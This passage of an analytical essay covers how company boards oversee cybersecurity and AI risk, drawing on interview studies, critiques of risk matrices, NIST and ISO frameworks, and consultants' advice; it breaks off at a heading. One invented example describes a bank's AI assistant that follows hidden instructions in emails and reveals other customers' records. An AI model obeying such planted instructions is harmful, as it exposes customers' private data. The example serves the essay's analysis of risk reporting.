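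Lowry and colleagues use "coaching" to cover both the basic lessons CISOs give boards and other ways boards rely on them. Basic lessons do little harm and are probably necessary. But CISOs also told boards what to expect from a CISO. One presented a well-known security framework and explained, "This is what a good program should look like." Another advised the board on how mature the company's security should become, which is a strategic decision about how much risk to accept. A third steered directors towards a particular kind of audit because "they didn't know what they were asking for".

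One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask. In the study's online appendix, Lowry and colleagues quote a CISO, probably the same one, who found an article called "The Top 10 Questions Boards Should Ask CISOs", wrote out the answers, and put them in the board's files before anyone had asked. The answers may have been honest and useful, but a director who then asked one of the questions would hear only what the CISO had already chosen to say.

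The researchers call the result circular governance, in which the executives being overseen decide what their overseers see, ask and count as good. This can happen without bad faith, because a CISO who sincerely teaches the board everything they know will also teach it their mistakes. In one company, an expert director realized from the CISO's answers that the CISO was concentrating on keeping intruders out and not planning for those who had already got in. The company replaced the CISO, and the director doubted that the board would have known to do so otherwise. If that CISO had trained the directors, they would probably have learned to judge security by the strength of the outer defences, and might have been satisfied with the company's security.

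Earlier research on boards tended to blame powerful chief executives, or friendships between executives and directors, when management ended up controlling its own oversight. CISOs lack that kind of power, and many struggle to get other executives to take them seriously. Opdenbusch and colleagues still call them "the ones in power" because they can decide what reaches the board. That seems too strong for the CISO whose finance chief did all the presenting. Whoever controls the final version of the briefing has the power, and that may be the CISO or someone two levels up.

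### Sincere directors, symbolic oversight

Lowry and colleagues examined why some boards provide substantive oversight, which can find problems and change what management does, while others provide only symbolic oversight. They compared two theories. Agency theory holds that managers' interests differ from shareholders', so shareholders need a board to watch the managers, and it assumes that directors know enough to do so. Institutional theory predicts that organizations unsure what works will copy whatever regulators, professional bodies and respected competitors treat as proper. They concluded that agency theory better describes boards with real expertise, and institutional theory better describes boards without it.

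Nonexpert boards received regular reports, attended training, hired consultants and asked questions, much as expert boards did. The nonexpert directors believed that their oversight worked. One said that boards work "really hard" at cybersecurity and reported feeling "pretty good about it". Researchers had often assumed instead that directors knowingly do these things for show, to reassure outsiders.

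If that is typical, stricter liability would not help much. A director who thinks she is already doing the job well will probably respond to the threat of a lawsuit by doing more of what she already does and keeping more detailed minutes.

### What the board decides

After a briefing, the board mostly decides how much money to spend. Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed 18 people, 11 of whom said that setting the right budget was the only cybersecurity decision their boards were involved in. One CISO could not remember the board dictating anything in two or three years. Another was repeatedly asked, "Are we giving you enough money?" A third had to ask the board for less money and more challenge.

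Budgets appeal to directors because they have spent their careers comparing sums of money, and because approving an increase looks like taking the threat seriously. But a larger budget might be spent on the wrong things. One nonexpert American director told Lowry and colleagues that there was no limit to what companies would spend to "check the box", often without understanding how much the spending reduced the risk.

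Opdenbusch and colleagues suggest other decisions that a board could make without choosing software. It could set the longest shutdown the company will tolerate after an attack, or decide which countries to store its data in. Either decision would state the board's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it accepts. Seven of their interviewees used that term, but none explained how a board had set its appetite for cyber risk. The clearest example came from an executive who said a company should decide in advance whether it would pay a ransom in Bitcoin. Some of the CISOs Learmount interviewed said their company's appetite was "implicit, never written down", so they had to guess it.

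Some briefings did make the risk clear to directors. One CISO made a "breakthrough" with the board by comparing a ransom demand to losing the company's Asia-Pacific business for a quarter. At a British healthcare trust, an exercise showed that two weeks without pathology systems could kill patients, which "changed the tone overnight", according to its chief executive. Directors could understand both the comparison and the exercise without technical training, but they had to trust the person who had chosen the scenario and estimated the damage.

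### Two directors who did more than they had to

A few directors put in extra work on cybersecurity between meetings, which Lowry and colleagues call "stepping up". The researchers describe two of them, labelled D-5 and D-20, in detail.

D-5, an expert director who worked as a chief information officer elsewhere, suggested that the board commission an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what worried her, she replied, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The review went ahead, and the security team had to measure how developed its defences were and plan improvements. The company's CISO called her intervention a "kick in the ass" and one of the better things to have happened to the team. The CISO said that without her, the company certainly would not have had the outside review and might never have measured its progress this way.

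One director, D-20, was not an expert but volunteered to meet the chief information officer and the CISO every two months to go through security issues in depth. D-20 found it "pretty overwhelming". The chief information officer said the meetings amounted to three or four hours of training for the director. The meetings took up the executives' time without improving the company's security, at least in the short run.

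The researchers take the contrast as evidence that effort without expertise achieves less. That interpretation fits their other interviews, but this comparison involves only two people at two companies, and D-5 asked for an outside review while D-20 asked for meetings with the executives. A director without expertise could also ask for an outside review and might get much of the same benefit.

Expertise probably mattered in less visible ways. D-5's CISO thought the other directors would have wanted to know only that the company was protected and someone competent was in charge. D-5 was interested enough to insist, and knew enough to judge what the reviewers found. D-20's meetings may also have helped later, if the director went on to ask better questions. The study does not follow either director long enough to tell.

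### Does the board need an expert?

Of the 15 nonexpert directors whose views Lowry and colleagues classified, eight said that cybersecurity expertise was not necessary for effective oversight, five said it was and two took no clear side. Four of the five expert directors and 12 of 16 executives and consultants said it was necessary.

The nonexperts had serious arguments against giving a cybersecurity expert a board seat. Directors have to oversee the whole business, they argued, and a former CISO who can contribute on only one subject takes a seat from someone with wider experience. One said, "We're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business." Another thought that people with the least technical knowledge sometimes understand business risk better because they don't get lost in the detail. They also argued that a director's expertise may be out of date after five years,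 that shareholders expect the company to employ experts, and that the board can hire consultants to check those experts' work. Some feared that the other directors would leave everything to the expert.

Proudfoot and Madnick make the strongest recent version of this case in *Harvard Business Review*, drawing on interviews with more than 75 directors and executives. They quote a director from Silicon Valley, "the tech and cyber guy" on several boards, who struggles to keep up with AI and cybersecurity. They advise directors to concentrate on choosing and supervising good security executives, which many already know how to do from running companies. Directors should notice whether briefings are clear and relevant, and watch how executives perform in real or simulated incidents.

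The experts reply that a nonexpert cannot judge these executives well enough. One expert director told Lowry and colleagues that most boards can only "assess the credibility of the executives that are put in front of them". The director was describing a failure, but Proudfoot and Madnick recommend something close to this. A board that values clear, reassuring briefings may promote the kind of charming CISO whom the consultant had seen outtalk directors.

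Simulated attacks are a better test than presentations, because directors can see for themselves whether the executives know whom to call and how to keep the business running. But whoever writes the scenario may leave out the weakness that matters most.

The experts said similarly that a board relying on consultants may be outsourcing its oversight, and that directors who cannot judge the CISO's work may not be able to judge a consultant's either. They also doubted that short courses could replace hands-on experience. Some added that general technology experience was not enough, because cybersecurity is a separate discipline. D-5's case is some evidence against this last point, since her CISO credited the improvements to her being "an IT person".

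Not all security executives wanted an expert on the board. One said general awareness might be enough for the level of oversight boards provide, and another said it depended on the company. A third worried that an expert director could get too involved and take up the security team's time. Opdenbusch and colleagues also heard mixed views, and they doubt that one expert would do much to correct the imbalance, since that person might carry the whole burden. One non-executive director in their study argued that every director should know a little about cybersecurity, rather than one being the expert. The same director had noticed that executives were now sending more technical people to meetings because of the director's own questions.

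In one American interview, a nonexpert director invited the company's CISO to join the call. When the researchers asked whether an expert on the board would improve oversight, the director said, "I don't see how it would." The CISO disagreed, saying that an expert would make oversight deeper and more structured.

I find the experts' case stronger on what happens during a briefing, and the nonexperts' case stronger on what a whole board needs.

 

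An expert director can follow the CISO's answers and press further, and that ability is hard to replace. But a board can't determine from this alone how many of its dozen or so seats should go to specialists. Finding out whether expert directors prevent breaches would require data on what happened to companies that appointed them, which interviews can't provide.

### From cybersecurity to AI

*The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary by Lowry and colleagues of their own study, names AI among the areas that raise similar problems. Lowry and colleagues have not tested this, but some of their findings should carry over. Most directors depend on managers to explain AI, as they do with cybersecurity, and there is even less agreement about good practice. Boards in that position let CISOs define good security. They will probably let whoever runs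 AI define good AI in much the same way, and have the same trouble with the second and third questions.

Boards could get a more filtered account of AI risk than of cybersecurity risk. Part of a CISO's job is to find danger, and finding it can help win a larger budget. Whoever briefs the board on an AI system often wants approval to expand it, so has less to gain from dwelling on its failures. On the other hand, directors might be less afraid of looking ignorant about AI, because so many already admit that their boards know little about it.

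Expertise may also help less with some AI risks. Criminals attack companies constantly, so security staff learn from experience which defences fail. Companies that use AI to answer customers or assess loans can build up similar experience. Nobody has a comparable record for a powerful model that escapes its developer's control, and specialists disagree about how likely that is. An expert director could still notice a missing test or a weak argument, but would have less basis for judging which protections are adequate.

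The boards of frontier developers also differ from those in the two studies in that some of their directors may have technical backgrounds, and their chief executives can be far more powerful than any CISO. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 developers' published safety frameworks and found that most left the chief executive substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge from the board. Anthropic's board receives reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards, but the boards in the cybersecurity studies also received regular reports and had difficulty when they needed to question them.

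The decision is also different. A board that spends too little on security can usually spend more next year. An AI developer's board may have to decide whether to release a model, and withdrawing it later would not undo any harm it had already helped cause. A safety executive who opposed the release might have to say so in front of the chief executive who wanted it.

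## How frameworks and risk scores reshape what the board sees

Before an AI problem reaches the board, someone usually turns it into a rating so directors can compare it with fraud, lawsuits and supply shortages. Much of the detail disappears, even when nobody is trying to look good, because the forms have no room for it.

### From a test result to a coloured box

Suppose a bank's security team sends the bank's AI customer-service assistant emails with hidden instructions, and in 14 of 200 attempts the assistant reveals another customer's records. (The numbers are invented.) The team enters the finding in a risk register, a list with one row for each risk. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a register template with columns for a short description, likelihood, impact, the planned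 response and its cost, the person responsible and the current status. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the "exposure".

In the test, 7 per cent of attempts worked, but the register requires the chance of a serious theft within a year, which also depends on how many criminals try. With little evidence, a manager picks a likelihood band, perhaps 20 to 50 per cent, and an impact of $10–100 million. On five-point scales, these score 4 and 3, which multiply to 12, a score the bank colours amber.

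Risk managers then merge the registers of separate systems into one for each business unit, and those into one for the whole company. According to NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), they may drop columns, convert "high, medium, low" into 1, 2, 3, and combine similar risks. In one example, a manager combines the theft of business documents, patients' health records and employees' financial information into a single entry. NIST warns that the entry must still describe the type of information, since each theft could have a different likelihood and impact. Finally, senior leaders pick the top risks for a short list called the enterprise risk profile.

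By then the bank's finding may be one part of a line such as "Customer data loss: 12, amber, improving, within appetite". "Improving" means only that the score has fallen since last quarter, perhaps because the team added a filter that nobody has yet tried to get around. The trend is also unreliable because likelihoods are scored in bands. If a band runs from 5 to 20 per cent, a rise from 6 to 19 per cent leaves the score unchanged, while a rise from 19 to 21 per cent increases it.

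To limit this, NIST recommends that each risk keep an identifier so that people can trace it to the original register, that any manager be able to see the raw entries, and that formulas not replace judgement. But NIST also expects risk managers to leave out risks that occur very infrequently "or are of low enough consequence" when they prepare the next level's register. A manager who took that literally could remove a rare but catastrophic risk before any director saw it.

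### Comparing a score with risk appetite

"Within appetite" is meaningful only if the board has defined its appetite precisely enough to compare a risk with it. NIST separates appetite, a broad statement from the top, from tolerance, a limit that staff can measure. In its example, the appetite is for email to be available for "the large majority" of the day, and the tolerance is no outage longer than five minutes during core hours. A board that declares a "low appetite for AI risk" without such a limit leaves management to decide whether a score of 12 is low. One non-executive told Opdenbusch and colleagues that boards "don't always understand risk appetite".

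Other figures on a board page can be accurate but irrelevant. An executive in the same study recalled showing the board that attempts to knock the firm's systems offline with floods of traffic had fallen from 28 in 2016 to eight in the latest year. The drop was good news about attackers' behaviour, but it didn't show whether the firm could withstand the next attempt. A CISO said that boards "love" to see how mature their security is compared with competitors', but a company with weak defences can still be above average if most of its industry is weaker. Opdenbusch and colleagues also cite earlier research in which CISOs reported numbers they considered worthless, because the board demanded them.

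### Two risks on one matrix

Scores like the bank's come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. In a second invented example, a company divides each side into five bands, numbered 1 to 5. The bands for annual likelihood are under 1 per cent, 1–5, 5–20, 20–50 and over 50 per cent. The bands for impact are under $1 million, $1–10 million, $10–100 million, $100 million–1 billion and over $1 billion. The score is the likelihood band's number multiplied by the impact band's number.

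| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood per year | 60% (band 5) | 0.8% (band 1) |
| Loss if it happens | $20 million (band 3) | $20 billion (band 5) |
| Score | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected loss per year | $12 million | $160 million |

A scores three times as high as B, although B's expected loss is about 13 times larger. If the company colours scores of 15 and above red, directors will see A in red and may not see B at all. No risk in the lowest likelihood band can score more than 5, however large the loss. B therefore gets the same score as a 60 per cent chance of losing $500,000, which has an expected loss of only $300,000. Because the top impact band has no ceiling, a $2 billion loss and a $200 billion loss also get the same impact score.

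Part of the error comes from multiplying the band numbers. Each impact band covers losses about ten times larger than the one below, but its number is only one higher. Suppose the company instead labelled the impact bands 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and used rough midpoints for likelihood, 75 per cent for the top band and 0.5 per cent for the bottom. A would then score 75 × 100 = 7,500 and B 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, so the two scores would be much closer. If losses of $10–100 billion also had their own band, labelled 100,000, B would score 50,000 and rank first, so a better-designed matrix could get this pair right.

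Expected loss also has limits. The $160 million figure may understate how much B matters, because the company might survive A every year but not survive B once. On the other hand, the 0.8 per cent likelihood is an estimate. If the true likelihood were 0.05 per cent, B's expected loss would be $10 million, less than A's.

### What Cox proved, and what people can read

In 2008 Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent). It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one, so a company that spends according to the ratings may spend badly.

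One of his results explains the trouble with Risk B. Suppose that any risk rated red must at least be larger than any risk rated green. The cell for the lowest likelihood and the highest impact includes risks with almost no chance of happening, so their expected loss is close to zero. Some of these are smaller than risks in a green cell, so the cell cannot be red. But it also contains Risk B, and no single colour suits both Risk B and the risks that are close to zero.

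Risk matrices do worst when likelihood falls as impact rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through Cox's proof, explains that ranking the risks at random can then be better than using the matrix. For example, a two-by-two grid might have scales that run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, with every risk's likelihood and impact adding up to 0.75. A risk at 0.4 and 0.35 is low on both scales, and the product is 0.14. A risk at 0.65 and 0.1 is high on one scale, so it gets a higher rating, but its product is only 0.065. Whenever this grid gives two such risks different ratings, it puts them in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Real risks don't fall on an exact line, so this is a worst case, but small accidents are usually common and disasters rare, which is the same general pattern.

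Later critics mostly added to the list of faults. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, examines 30 papers that promoted matrices as best practice. It discusses known faults, including centring bias, which is people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale.

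In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understand risk matrices, using two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw flood risks either on a matrix or in a short text. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 6.8 out of 8 basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely. On harder questions, about how much risks differed or which reduction was larger, they averaged only 7.6 out of 18. People who read the text averaged 7.2 on the harder questions, which was not significantly different.

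In the second experiment, the researchers changed the labels on the scales from 1–5 to 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, to show that each level was five times the last. The average score on the harder questions rose from 7.6 to 10.4. The labels mattered more than the grid, since people who read a text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.9, slightly above those who saw a matrix with the same labels and key. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the same Cambridge group, presents a redesigned matrix whose cells also grow with the risk. People who used it scored 11 out of 18, but Sutherland and colleagues found that people using an ordinary grid with the same labels did almost as well.

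Directors are probably better with numbers than the average participant, but this may not help much. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56 per cent of ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93 per cent for ordinary graphs. People also tend to overvalue a change that moves a risk across a colour boundary, and the Winton Centre reports that this bias is strongest among highly numerate people. A board might therefore prefer a small improvement that turns a red box amber over a larger one that leaves it red.

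Filling in a risk matrix makes managers think through what could happen and what they would do about it, and directors can take in many risks on one page. In Sutherland and colleagues' second experiment, people with a matrix did modestly better than people with text across the easy and hard questions combined. A matrix with well-labelled scales seems a reasonable way to decide which familiar risks to discuss first, if the company knows roughly how often they occur.

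### Why AI strains the scores further

A bank can estimate credit losses from thousands of past loans. Most serious AI failures have no such history, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. After three years without a given type of disaster, a company can rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only annual likelihoods above about 63 per cent. Ruling out anything above 1 per cent would take about 300 years without a disaster. Companies could gather that evidence faster by pooling their records, but only if their systems were similar.

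*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with aviation. The US aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Aircraft engineers can estimate such small probabilities by mapping how failures lead to one another. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to break scenarios into steps in the same way and have experts estimate the probability of each. This would make the estimates easier to check, but many would still be guesses.

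The likelihoods also change. A company may replace the model behind a product between two board meetings, leaving the board with a score for a system no longer in use. Even without a new model, the data an AI system relies on can change unexpectedly and affect how well it works, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) points out. An arrow from last quarter's score to this quarter's shows a trend only if both scores describe the same thing.

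Better estimates help less when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose Risk B is $20 billion of damage to the public, and the company that could cause it is worth $1 billion. Its shareholders can lose at most $1 billion, so their expected loss from B is $8 million, less than the $12 million from A. For them, ranking A above B is correct. To see the other $19 billion, a board would need a separate column for harm to other people.

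It would also need a limit for that column. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limit, because the public bears the risk. They wrote that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity, so developers were setting it implicitly when they chose their safeguards. Where severity is hard to quantify, they suggest describing a scenario in words and limiting its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, a limit that a director could reject as too high without technical training.

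### What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 send to a board

Many companies use a general framework to manage AI risk. NIST's voluntary framework has four functions: "govern" (set policies and responsibilities), "map" (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), "measure" (test and track the risks) and "manage" (decide what to do about them). It covers harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment, a much wider range than a company's own losses.

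NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST still listed a revision as in progress on its website.

Little of this has to reach a board. NIST's list of outcomes includes "executive leadership" taking responsibility for decisions about AI risk. myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-2.3*, a page on a compliance website, adds that senior leaders should stay aware of the risks and affirm the company's appetite for them. Executives could do all of this without telling the independent directors anything. Directors might get a statement that the company "aligns with NIST", or a maturity score for each function, but neither would include what the tests found. NIST does not certify companies against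 the framework, so such a statement is often the company's own judgement.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, allows certification. A company that adopts it sets up an AI management system with assigned roles, risk assessments, monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. NIST has published a table matching the standard's clauses to its own framework, in which executive responsibility is paired with the clauses on leadership and management review. The management review is the closest thing in the standard to a board paper. But "top management" may mean only the executives, in which case directors see the review only if someone passes it on.

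To certify a company, an outside auditor checks whether it has the required processes and follows them. This is useful because a company with no record of its AI systems, or nobody in charge of them, should fail. But the certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe or that the company's risk estimates are right. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept, so it could accept a large risk, document the decision and still pass. A director shown a certificate could ask which systems it covers and what problems the auditor found.

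NIST wants technology risks to fit even more closely into the same reports as other risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST published in October, recommends using technology risk registers as input to the enterprise risk profile. NIST's bulletin about the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" among the areas that technology risk management covers, alongside cybersecurity and privacy. The aim is for companies to describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms comparable to those used for other risks. This would help executives divide a budget, but it would also put more AI risks through the steps in which detail gets lost.

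### Compliance mistaken for safety

A consultant told Opdenbusch and colleagues about asking a company's head of compliance and risk management how the group handled risk. The head of compliance replied that a book listed the company's regulations, and "our risks are that we do not meet our regulations". The company's list of risks could not include a danger that no regulation covered, so it would omit much of what could go wrong with AI.

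Rules can also narrow directors' view of the danger. The people in the British study mostly wanted to prevent the loss of data, especially personal data, and the researchers suspect that privacy law and its fines are the reason. Hackers can also shut a company down or tamper with its records, and directors who think mainly about leaks may not ask about either.

Some evidence suggests that boards confuse compliance with safety, but it is thin. The story about the book of regulations comes from one consultant. Proudfoot and Madnick list the same mistake among boards' main failures, but they too rely on interviews, and nobody seems to have measured how many directors make it. Some companies clearly don't make it. One executive told Opdenbusch and colleagues that regulators were useful sources of information but that the company was "self-directed". The mistake is easy to understand, though,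 because a company can finish complying with a rule and prove it, but no one can prove that an AI system will not fail next year.

An outside audit is a partial remedy if the auditor is competent and independent. Some of the British interviewees doubted both. British financial regulators can require a report from a "skilled person", and one executive scoffed that this person was often a consultant who "used to work for a bank". Others pointed out that the firms that audit a company may also hope to sell it advice.

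However, rules and frameworks do get technical risks onto the board's agenda. Two of the five British CISOs said that regulation helped them win attention and money from the board, and one of them thought that without it cybersecurity "could get pushed down". All five CISOs and two of the four non-executives wanted to discuss cybersecurity in terms of risk, because directors already know how to talk about risk. NIST gives the same reason for using risk registers. One non-executive in finance had found cyber risk hard to measure, but the firm made progress by building on the framework it already used for market and credit risk.

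A shared vocabulary helps people who would otherwise not know where to start. But one of the consultants doubted that boards understood what a cyber risk could do to them, even when everyone called it a risk. A likelihood of "2" may come from decades of records for loan defaults and from one manager's guess for an AI failure, but the two look the same on the board page. A column stating whether each figure comes from data, tests or judgement would show the difference. NIST also recommends keeping a "risk detail record" of the assumptions behind each entry. Directors could ask to read it for the few risks that would do the most damage, whatever their score.

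## What consultants, director associations and AI assistants tell boards

A director who suspects that a risk score is a guess can ask management, but the answer will come from the people who produced the score. For a second opinion, directors can go to consultants, associations that train directors and, increasingly, AI tools that read board papers for them.

Boards often get outside help with cybersecurity, but may do so less often with AI. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 72 per cent of respondents reported individual training on cyber risk in the past year, and 62 per cent reported using external advisers. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey of company secretaries, lawyers and other governance staff, 77 per cent said their board had learned about AI from management briefings in the past six months, but only 26 per cent said it had heard from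 outside experts. Some of the difference in the use of outside help may be because Deloitte asked about six months rather than a year.

### Who hires the consultant

Consultants sell boards reviews of the company's systems, benchmarks against competitors, and briefings on new technology or law. A board that doubts management benefits most from a review, because only a review can uncover facts about the company that management has not reported.

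A review's findings depend heavily on its scope, and management often hires the consulting firm and drafts the scope, since it has the budget and knows the systems. Suppose a bank's board wants to know whether an AI system that assesses loans is safe. Consultants asked to "assess AI governance" may read policies, interview managers and write a favourable report without running the system. The same firm could reach a very different conclusion if asked to try to make the system give wrong or discriminatory decisions and to list every success. Deloitte's 2014 review of the British Post Office's faulty accounting system was of the first kind, based on documents without testing the system. Several experts told Lowry and colleagues that nonexpert directors may not know which kind of review they need, which leaves the choice to the executives under review.

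Consultants usually show managers a draft of their report so that managers can correct mistakes. This is reasonable, because outsiders who spend a few weeks at a company will get things wrong. But managers can also argue for softer wording, and a "critical weakness" can become an "area for improvement". The board may see only a summary that management wrote. Directors can prevent much of this without technical knowledge. They can hire the firm themselves, approve the scope, get the draft when management does, and meet the reviewers without executives present.

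A firm that finds a weakness often offers to fix it, so it has reason to exaggerate the problems it can solve and to go easy on the managers who will award the next contract. Rules on auditors' independence address part of this conflict of interest. Deloitte's survey report ends with a notice that some services "may not be available to attest clients", meaning companies for which it does work such as auditing the accounts. But a firm that does no such work for a company can review that company's AI controls and then sell it better ones. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors.

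The people Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed were sceptical of consultants, and one of them was a consultant himself. He said that boards want cybersecurity to work like a visit from a contractor, who tells them to change a few things and then leaves them in peace for years. When he tells them that they must "maintain some competence" of their own, they "just do not want to hear that". An executive said it was an "abdication of duty" for a board to leave its questioning to a consultant.

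Other interviewees valued outside reviews. One non-executive pointed out that a company's own staff have a conflict of interest when they test its defences. The best example of a review that worked is the one the expert director D-5 persuaded her board to commission, but that was one company, and D-5 knew enough to judge the results.

### What the free guidance covers

The large consulting and accounting firms also give boards a lot of free advice. EY's *An assessment of AI oversight effectiveness* lists points for directors to consider alone and then compare as a board. Deloitte's *AI Governance* covers oversight of AI and cyber risk, including attacks that AI speeds up. EY also published an article about a discussion it sponsored for directors of Fortune 250 companies, where AI dominated the conversation over a private dinner.

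EY responded quickly to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in late September 2026. On 1 October, Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues told companies in *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (2026) that trust "must now be proven", partly through independent assurance. In November, Smith, Link and colleagues advised more active oversight in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026). EY sells assurance and risk consulting, and its *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises a service for AI accountability. The advice may well be right, but a firm has less reason to write about problems that no client will pay it to solve.

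McKinsey's *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks*, the edited transcript of a 2026 panel held with NACD, is a good example of what directors hear. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of Logitech, said a board's role is to make sure the company "moves fast enough to capture the upside", with guardrails where failure is unacceptable. He described overseeing a company "for the benefit of our shareholders". The panel also discussed risk appetite, keeping humans involved in decisions, returns on AI spending and whether boards know enough about AI.

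Some of this advice is useful. After a faulty software update caused a worldwide outage in 2024, Gecht asked two boards how their companies could avoid the same thing. The question led to a review of their crisis plans, even though it was a version of "Could that happen to us?", which experts in the cybersecurity interviews had described as a mere reaction to the news.

Other advice is weaker. Manjula Talreja, who sits on the boards of four software companies, said that organizations can "lean on the vendor community for support" with AI risk. Vendors know their products best, but they also want to sell them, so a board that relies on them is depending on people with a stake in its decision, as it does when it relies on its own managers.

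The panel said very little about harm to outsiders. The introduction mentions bias, the head of security at United Airlines said that AI affects safety in air travel, and the moderator warned about AI agents that do the wrong thing inside a company. Nobody mentioned that a powerful model might help criminals attack other organizations or build a weapon, or that its developer might lose control of it. Those omissions are reasonable for a company that makes keyboards, but a frontier developer's board would need to learn about these risks elsewhere. Some guidance briefly covers harm outside the company. EY (2024) told boards to confirm that safeguards reduce risks to "companies and society".

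Guidance can also push boards towards speed. CIO Dive describes EY advice that boards should oversee the risk of not investing boldly enough in AI, which may now matter as much as traditional technology risks. In *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), EY recommends judging each member of management on targets for getting value from AI within the agreed risk appetite, such as launching an AI product. A manager with that target has a personal reason to play down a test result that would delay the launch. The risk appetite condition only helps if the board has set a limit precise enough to stop a launch.

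### Consultants' surveys

EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that companies were adopting autonomous AI faster than they were building controls, leaving an "AI governance gap". EY sells services to help close such gaps. Opdenbusch and colleagues do not consider consultancies' studies of boards' views on cybersecurity sound research, because the firms have business interests and do not disclose their methods or data.

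Applying that rule strictly to AI would exclude most of the available numbers on what boards know and do. The rule also seems too strict for Deloitte's survey, which gives the wording of its questions, the number of people who answered each one, and the size and industry of their companies. The survey covers 92 public companies and 14 private ones, and most respondents were not directors. It doesn't show who declined to take part. Surveys like this are good enough for a rough count of what boards do, but they are much weaker evidence that boards need what the sponsor sells.

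### Question lists and the second question

Director associations offer courses, handbooks and lists of questions for management. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for NACD, describes a technology company's board that asked its audit firm how the firm was using AI and keeping confidential information secure. These are good questions because they are specific and the board put them to someone outside management. NACD also wants the discussion to help directors see AI as "a tool for creating business value".

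A list of questions helps a director who would otherwise say nothing. It puts a subject on the agenda and makes management prepare an answer, which the board can compare with next year's. It also lets a director ask a basic question without seeming ignorant, because a respected body recommends it. Deloitte similarly tells directors that nobody has all the answers but everyone can commit to "asking the consequential questions".

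But management can read the list of questions too. A director might ask whether anyone has tested the company's customer-service assistant against attacks, and the head of AI might reply that an outside firm tested it in March and the company fixed every serious problem. This sounds complete, but someone who had run such tests might ask whether the company has changed the model since March, who decided which problems were serious, and whether the testers tried again after the fixes. No list can include all these questions, because each depends on the previous answer.

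An executive told Opdenbusch and colleagues that most boards rarely ask anything more searching than "Have you had penetration testing?" One expert director in the American study had seen nonexperts use NACD's lists without fully understanding the questions. A consultant thought boards were now smart enough to ask questions but not yet "smart enough to interpret what the CISO is saying".

The people whom directors oversee help write the guidance directors receive. NACD (2026) publishes its handbook on cyber risk with the Internet Security Alliance, whose own board consists mostly of CISOs and similar executives. These executives know which questions matter, and a CISO can't easily use a handbook written for every company to hide their own weaknesses. Using the handbook is therefore much safer than letting a company's CISO write the board's questions. But if CISOs as a profession overlook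 something, the handbook will probably omit it too.

Consultants also contribute to associations' guidance. Accenture is an NACD partner, and Metz, one of its managing directors, has written for NACD's magazine about the risk of AI decisions that a company cannot explain. A director who hears the same advice from a consultant and an association may mistake it for two independent opinions when it came from one firm.

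### Does training work?

Opdenbusch and colleagues describe the training available to directors as time-consuming and generic, and say that non-executives prefer to learn from one another at roundtables. They recommend short, regular sessions, some of them led by people other than the company's own CISO. NACD agrees that one briefing or an annual course does not make directors literate in cybersecurity, and also recommends regular outside testing and recovery exercises.

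NACD reports that directors' confidence in their cyber oversight rose as more of them took part in training. This doesn't show that the training works, because a course could make directors more confident even if it taught no one to find a problem. In NACD's 2025 data, 73 per cent of respondents agreed that their own understanding was strong enough for effective oversight, and only 27 per cent thought their board would benefit from recruiting a cybersecurity expert. Many of the nonexpert directors whom Lowry and colleagues interviewed were already confident in their oversight, but the experts thought this confidence was misplaced.

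A fairer test would give directors a briefing with several planted flaws, such as an outdated test or a missing system, and count how many they noticed before and after a course. It would also compare their results with those of directors who had not taken the course. NACD's survey and the two interview studies included no such test, so they can't show whether a course is worth a board's time.

### How many directors use AI

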